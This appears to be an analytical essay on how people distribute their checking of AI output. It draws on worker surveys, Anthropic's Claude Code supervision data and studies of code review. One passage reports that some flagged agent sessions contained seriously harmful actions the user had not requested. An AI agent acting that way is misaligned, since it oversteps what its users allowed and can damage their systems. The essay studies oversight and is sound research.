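Both results can be true of the same person. A manager who checks every board spreadsheet but accepts every restaurant shortlist without checking it would say that she usually verifies output and that she sometimes relies on it without evaluating it. Someone who skips checks at random could give the same answers, because neither question was about the stakes.

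Workers under more strain reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. This fits Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model, in which busy reviewers check only the riskier drafts. The same correlation would also appear if busy people checked less regardless of risk.

Commercial surveys give very different impressions of how often workers check AI output. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed more than 1,000 employed Americans, and 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). Omni Calculator, which runs online calculators, surveyed some 400 engineers and engineering students, and nearly nine in ten said they verify outputs before relying on them (Allwork.Space, *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It*, 2026). Engineers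 may well check more than other workers, but the two questions also differ. Someone who reviews one output in five could call that "occasionally" and also agree that she verifies outputs before relying on them, if she relies on only those few.

TechRadar ran Cawley's article *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (2026) under a headline that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. None of the surveys above found anything that extreme.

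People may also spend a lot of time checking. In a survey by the AI company UnlikelyAI, reported by Onrec, respondents estimated that employees at their organization spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its work. These are guesses about colleagues, and they combine checking with redoing. Even if the total is right, an average doesn't show whether the time went to the tasks that most needed checking.

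### People who use AI for everything

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) comes closer to addressing how users distribute their checking. The company, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK in April 2026. Of these, 280 didn't use chatbots, so the results on checking come from 1,045 to 1,165 people, depending on the question.

F-Secure divided the users into two groups. *Broad users* said they use chatbots for many tasks, or freely for many kinds of tasks. *Scoped users* said they use them only for certain kinds of tasks, or for simple or low-stakes ones.

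| How often they check answers | Broad users | Scoped users |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| Sometimes | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Regularly | 24.7% | 36.8% |

The people who use AI in the most parts of their lives check it least. This doesn't necessarily mean that people are checking in the wrong place, because the scoped group includes both people who avoid high stakes and people who have one particular use, which could be serious. For example, an accountant who asks a chatbot only about tax law belongs to this group.

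F-Secure also suggests that people who already checked less may have been more comfortable using AI for more things. This explanation doesn't assume that they misjudged individual tasks. Whether their approach is a mistake depends on how often the answers are wrong, which the survey can't measure.

The same report has a wider gap on what seems to be a different question. Among people who use chatbots for many kinds of tasks, 59.7% accept an answer once it sounds right, compared with 28.6% of those who keep to low-stakes tasks. Accepting what sounds right still involves a quick check, because the person has read the answer and would question one that sounded wrong, but this check is poor at catching plausible errors.

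F-Secure's published results don't establish its conclusion that checking does not increase with the sensitivity of the task. They show how often each person checks in general and, separately, what people use chatbots for. Someone who checks only medical answers and someone who checks only recipes both count as checking sometimes.

When surveys ask about specific subjects, people describe checking more selectively. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, found that many people verify AI-generated search answers through traditional sources when the subject is health or politics. About a third said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. In *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* (2026), a survey for Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, consumers also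 reported checking AI information elsewhere. But people can describe themselves as more selective than they are, as many did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

### What agent users let through

Logs show what people did, whatever they say about it. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also tracked how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

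Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but many interruptions aren't checks. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. They interrupted another 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and at other times because they had got what they needed or wanted to take over. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, new users supply context or a correction in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%.

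It's also unclear whether individual users changed their habits. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so someone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that new users approved actions by hand partly because that was the default.

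Anthropic doesn't report how approvals or interruptions vary with the risk of an action or with whether it can be undone. In the closest data, an AI model scored nearly a million actions from 1 to 10 on how much harm each could do and how independently the agent was acting.

| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Showing patients' medical records to users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
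| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

The first three rows suggest that people supervise riskier work more closely, and Anthropic found few types of action that scored high on both measures. But these rows come from a list of extreme cases, so they can't show a trend. The last row gives reason to doubt the scores, because an agent trading money by itself received a lower risk score than a bug fix. Some of the trades may have been simulated, in which case the low score would be correct but the example wouldn't be evidence about real money.

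Data from Anthropic's own employees provide some evidence that people supervise AI less closely when it makes fewer errors. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks, as judged by an AI, doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, users may have checked the work just as carefully and found less to correct.

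Many users also decide in advance not to check certain commands. Anthropic's article on Claude Code's automated approval mode reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allow practically anything. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program covers both one that counts words and one that deletes a customer database. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off.

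Once a user has such a rule, her approvals can't depend on the stakes of a particular command. She may still be right to use it if nearly all the commands are harmless and a colleague will review the finished code, since approving each one separately would waste her time. The rule is harder to defend for commands that cause immediate damage, such as deleting the database, because a review the next day comes too late.

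### Which code changes get a closer look

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that someone reviews before it becomes part of the main code. The comments and waiting times on public pull requests are a rough record of how much review each change received.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that the number of comments on a change depends mostly on its size and how widely it is spread across the code. Waiting time was much harder to predict, since a change can sit in a queue for reasons unrelated to its contents. The features available at submission explained about 12% of the variation in waiting time. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also found that larger changes received more review. In that study, changes by agents tended either to be accepted instantly or to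 fail after repeated revisions.

Reviewers can reasonably estimate how long a check will take from the size of a code change. Size is a poor guide to the stakes, however, since changing one line can disable a password check and reformatting a thousand lines may affect nothing.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related changes waited longer than their other changes, and that reviewers accepted them 15.8 percentage points less often. For changes written by people, the gap in acceptance was 4.3 points. Part of the difference may reflect the size or complexity of the changes, because the gap for agents was only 6.8 points in one group of changes with descriptions of similar length.

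The paper concludes that reviewers examine agents' security changes more closely. That may be right, but an acceptance rate depends on the quality of the changes as well as the reviewer's care. Suppose reviewers catch half of all bad changes and never reject a good one. If 20% of ordinary changes and 50% of security changes are bad, the acceptance rate will be 15 percentage points lower for security changes, even though reviewers check both equally closely. Longer waits are also ambiguous evidence, since bad changes take time to fix.

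Reviewers also respond to visible signs of trouble. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) looked at changes by agents whose written description didn't match the code. Reviewers accepted fewer of these changes, and the ones they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16 hours for other accepted changes. The difference remained after adjusting for the size of the change and the type of task, though it rests on only 115 accepted changes with a serious mismatch. Because reviewers can see a mismatch, these delays don't show what happens to a change whose description is accurate but whose code contains a silent defect.

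Researchers disagree on whether agents' code gets more review than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than people's, but agents' changes were accepted sooner overall. Both differences were negligible. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort* found a longer median wait for agents' changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that much of this research uses the same dataset, and that the results reverse depending on which agents, projects and cut-offs researchers choose.

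### Errors that became public

Cases like that of the lawyers who filed invented citations show that serious errors sometimes get past professionals, but they can't show how often professionals neglect to check.

Suppose someone compiles a list of 1,000 court filings with invented citations. That would be 5% of AI-assisted filings if lawyers used AI for 20,000 filings in the same period, but 0.05% if they used it for two million. Even with the right total, you couldn't tell from the list how many lawyers looked up their citations, because a lawyer who finds a fake one and deletes it leaves no public record.

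The list would also mainly contain the errors that are easiest to prove. An opposing lawyer can quickly establish that a case doesn't exist, but may not notice that a real case has been slightly misdescribed. If judges began to look up every citation, the list would grow even if lawyers were checking more than before.

Surveys of companies have a related problem, because a company with excellent checking may still have to report harm from AI mistakes. IT Brief UK reports a survey by GoTo, a software company, in which nearly one in four IT leaders said AI mistakes had already affected customers, clients or profits. A company that uses 10,000 AI outputs a week and lets through one harmful error per 10,000 will have about one incident a week, so its leaders would have to answer yes.

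Choosing records because something looked wrong can distort a comparison even when the totals are known. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. But the rates across all sessions also depend on how often each kind was flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, for example, such actions would have been slightly more common in automated sessions overall. People may also keep manual approval for projects where more can go wrong, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

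### Other reasons for light checking

If a company's records showed that employees checked trivial work carefully while expensive mistakes got through, the employees might be misjudging where to look. But the pattern could also have other causes, some of which would make their behavior reasonable.

Serious work may take longer to check. In the search model, if a job has ten times as much at stake but its errors take ten times as long to find, it is no more worth checking than the smaller job (ignoring repairs). In F-Secure's survey, the most common reason for not checking an answer was the lack of a reliable source to check it against (37.5% of users), while 19.2% said that checking takes too long. Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, says in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that it is hard to know when to stop checking, because the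 person doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it looks like.

If effort keeps people from checking, they should check more when checking is easier, as they did with the highlighted mazes. Effort is a poor explanation for why people don't check invented citations, which take little time to look up. It also doesn't explain the 34.4% of F-Secure's users who said they hadn't checked because the answer already looked good enough. They may have been right about most of those answers, but their reason depended on how often they expected errors.

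The worker may also bear too little of the loss to care, as in Huang and colleagues' model. In GoTo's survey, 43% of employees said they had used AI-generated content that they suspected was poor or contained errors, so more suspicion wouldn't have helped them. In the search model, a worker gains nothing by looking for errors if repairing a mistake would take more of her time than the mistake itself would. Feigh cites research showing that people are less likely to fix an error they have found when the repair takes more work.

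But Feigh thinks the main problem is that workers remain responsible for the result after the AI has taken over much of the practical control. She argues that they need the time, training and authority to check it. An employer could test the two explanations by giving some teams more time and sending other teams' mistakes back to the people who let them through. If only the second group checks expensive jobs more carefully, the workers had enough time but lacked the incentive.

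A third possibility is that people give AI the jobs that matter least. Suppose a worker has 80 small jobs and 20 important ones. She delegates 78 of the small jobs and two of the important ones, and checks only the important two. Her colleague, with the same workload, delegates all 100 and checks ten of the important ones. He checks 10% of the AI's work and she checks 2.5%, so he would look more careful in a survey, even though he leaves ten important outputs unchecked and she leaves none.

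Anthropic's finding that agents rarely act with high autonomy on high-risk tasks somewhat supports this explanation. F-Secure's consumer survey is less reassuring. A third of respondents ask chatbots for personal advice about health, money or relationships, and a quarter have followed AI advice on a major decision, but the survey doesn't show how many checked that advice first.

Finally, a worker may expect someone else to catch the error. Two-thirds of respondents in GoTo's survey said that checking other people's poor AI work adds to their workload, so later reviewers do some of the checking. This can be efficient, because the reviewer may know more or see problems that the author can't. But it can also leave nobody checking. A reviewer who assumes that the author has already spent the ideal time checking has no reason to check further. If the author skipped the check because they expected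 the reviewer to do it, all of the errors get through, even though both made sensible decisions given what they believed about each other.

Managers often do the later review, and they may trust AI more than the people whose work they approve do. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 workers in which a third of managers and executives said they trust AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees. The question was about trust, so managers may still check. A company could test whether employees check less when they expect a later review by telling some of them, truthfully, that nobody will review their work again, and seeing whether they check more.

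### Records that could settle the question

To show that people are checking the wrong things, a researcher has to find time that would have prevented more loss somewhere else. In the search model, one more minute of checking saves on average

share of accepted outputs that are still wrong × (c − R)/κ

A company can estimate the first part by having independent auditors check a random sample of accepted work, without knowing how often the agent was wrong to begin with. Suppose the audit finds errors in 0.2% of payments and 7% of spreadsheets, and an error costs $18,000 in a payment and $2,000 in a spreadsheet. If κ is five minutes for both and repairs are negligible, another minute of checking would save $7.20 on a payment and $28 on a spreadsheet. The company should therefore move some checking time from payments to spreadsheets, even though each wrong payment costs nine times as much. If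 the two savings were equal, the time would be allocated correctly, even if the company spent many more minutes on one task than the other.

The audit would have to be large, because a sample of 500 payments would contain about one error, which is too few to estimate a rate. Planting errors and timing how long people take to find them would help estimate κ, though the planted errors would need to resemble real ones.

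The records should also show which jobs people did by hand, what evidence they opened, who reviewed the work afterwards and who bore the loss. An agent's log doesn't record what a user read in another window or how a mistake affected the business a month later. This limit applies even to large datasets, such as the one in a later Anthropic study of Claude Code, which covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people.

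A company could also skip most of the modeling and test a different division of time directly. It could ask a random half of its reviewers to move ten minutes a day from the work they check most to the work the audit suggests they are neglecting. If total losses fall in that half with no change in total time, the original division was wrong, whether or not errors turn up at the rate the search model assumes.
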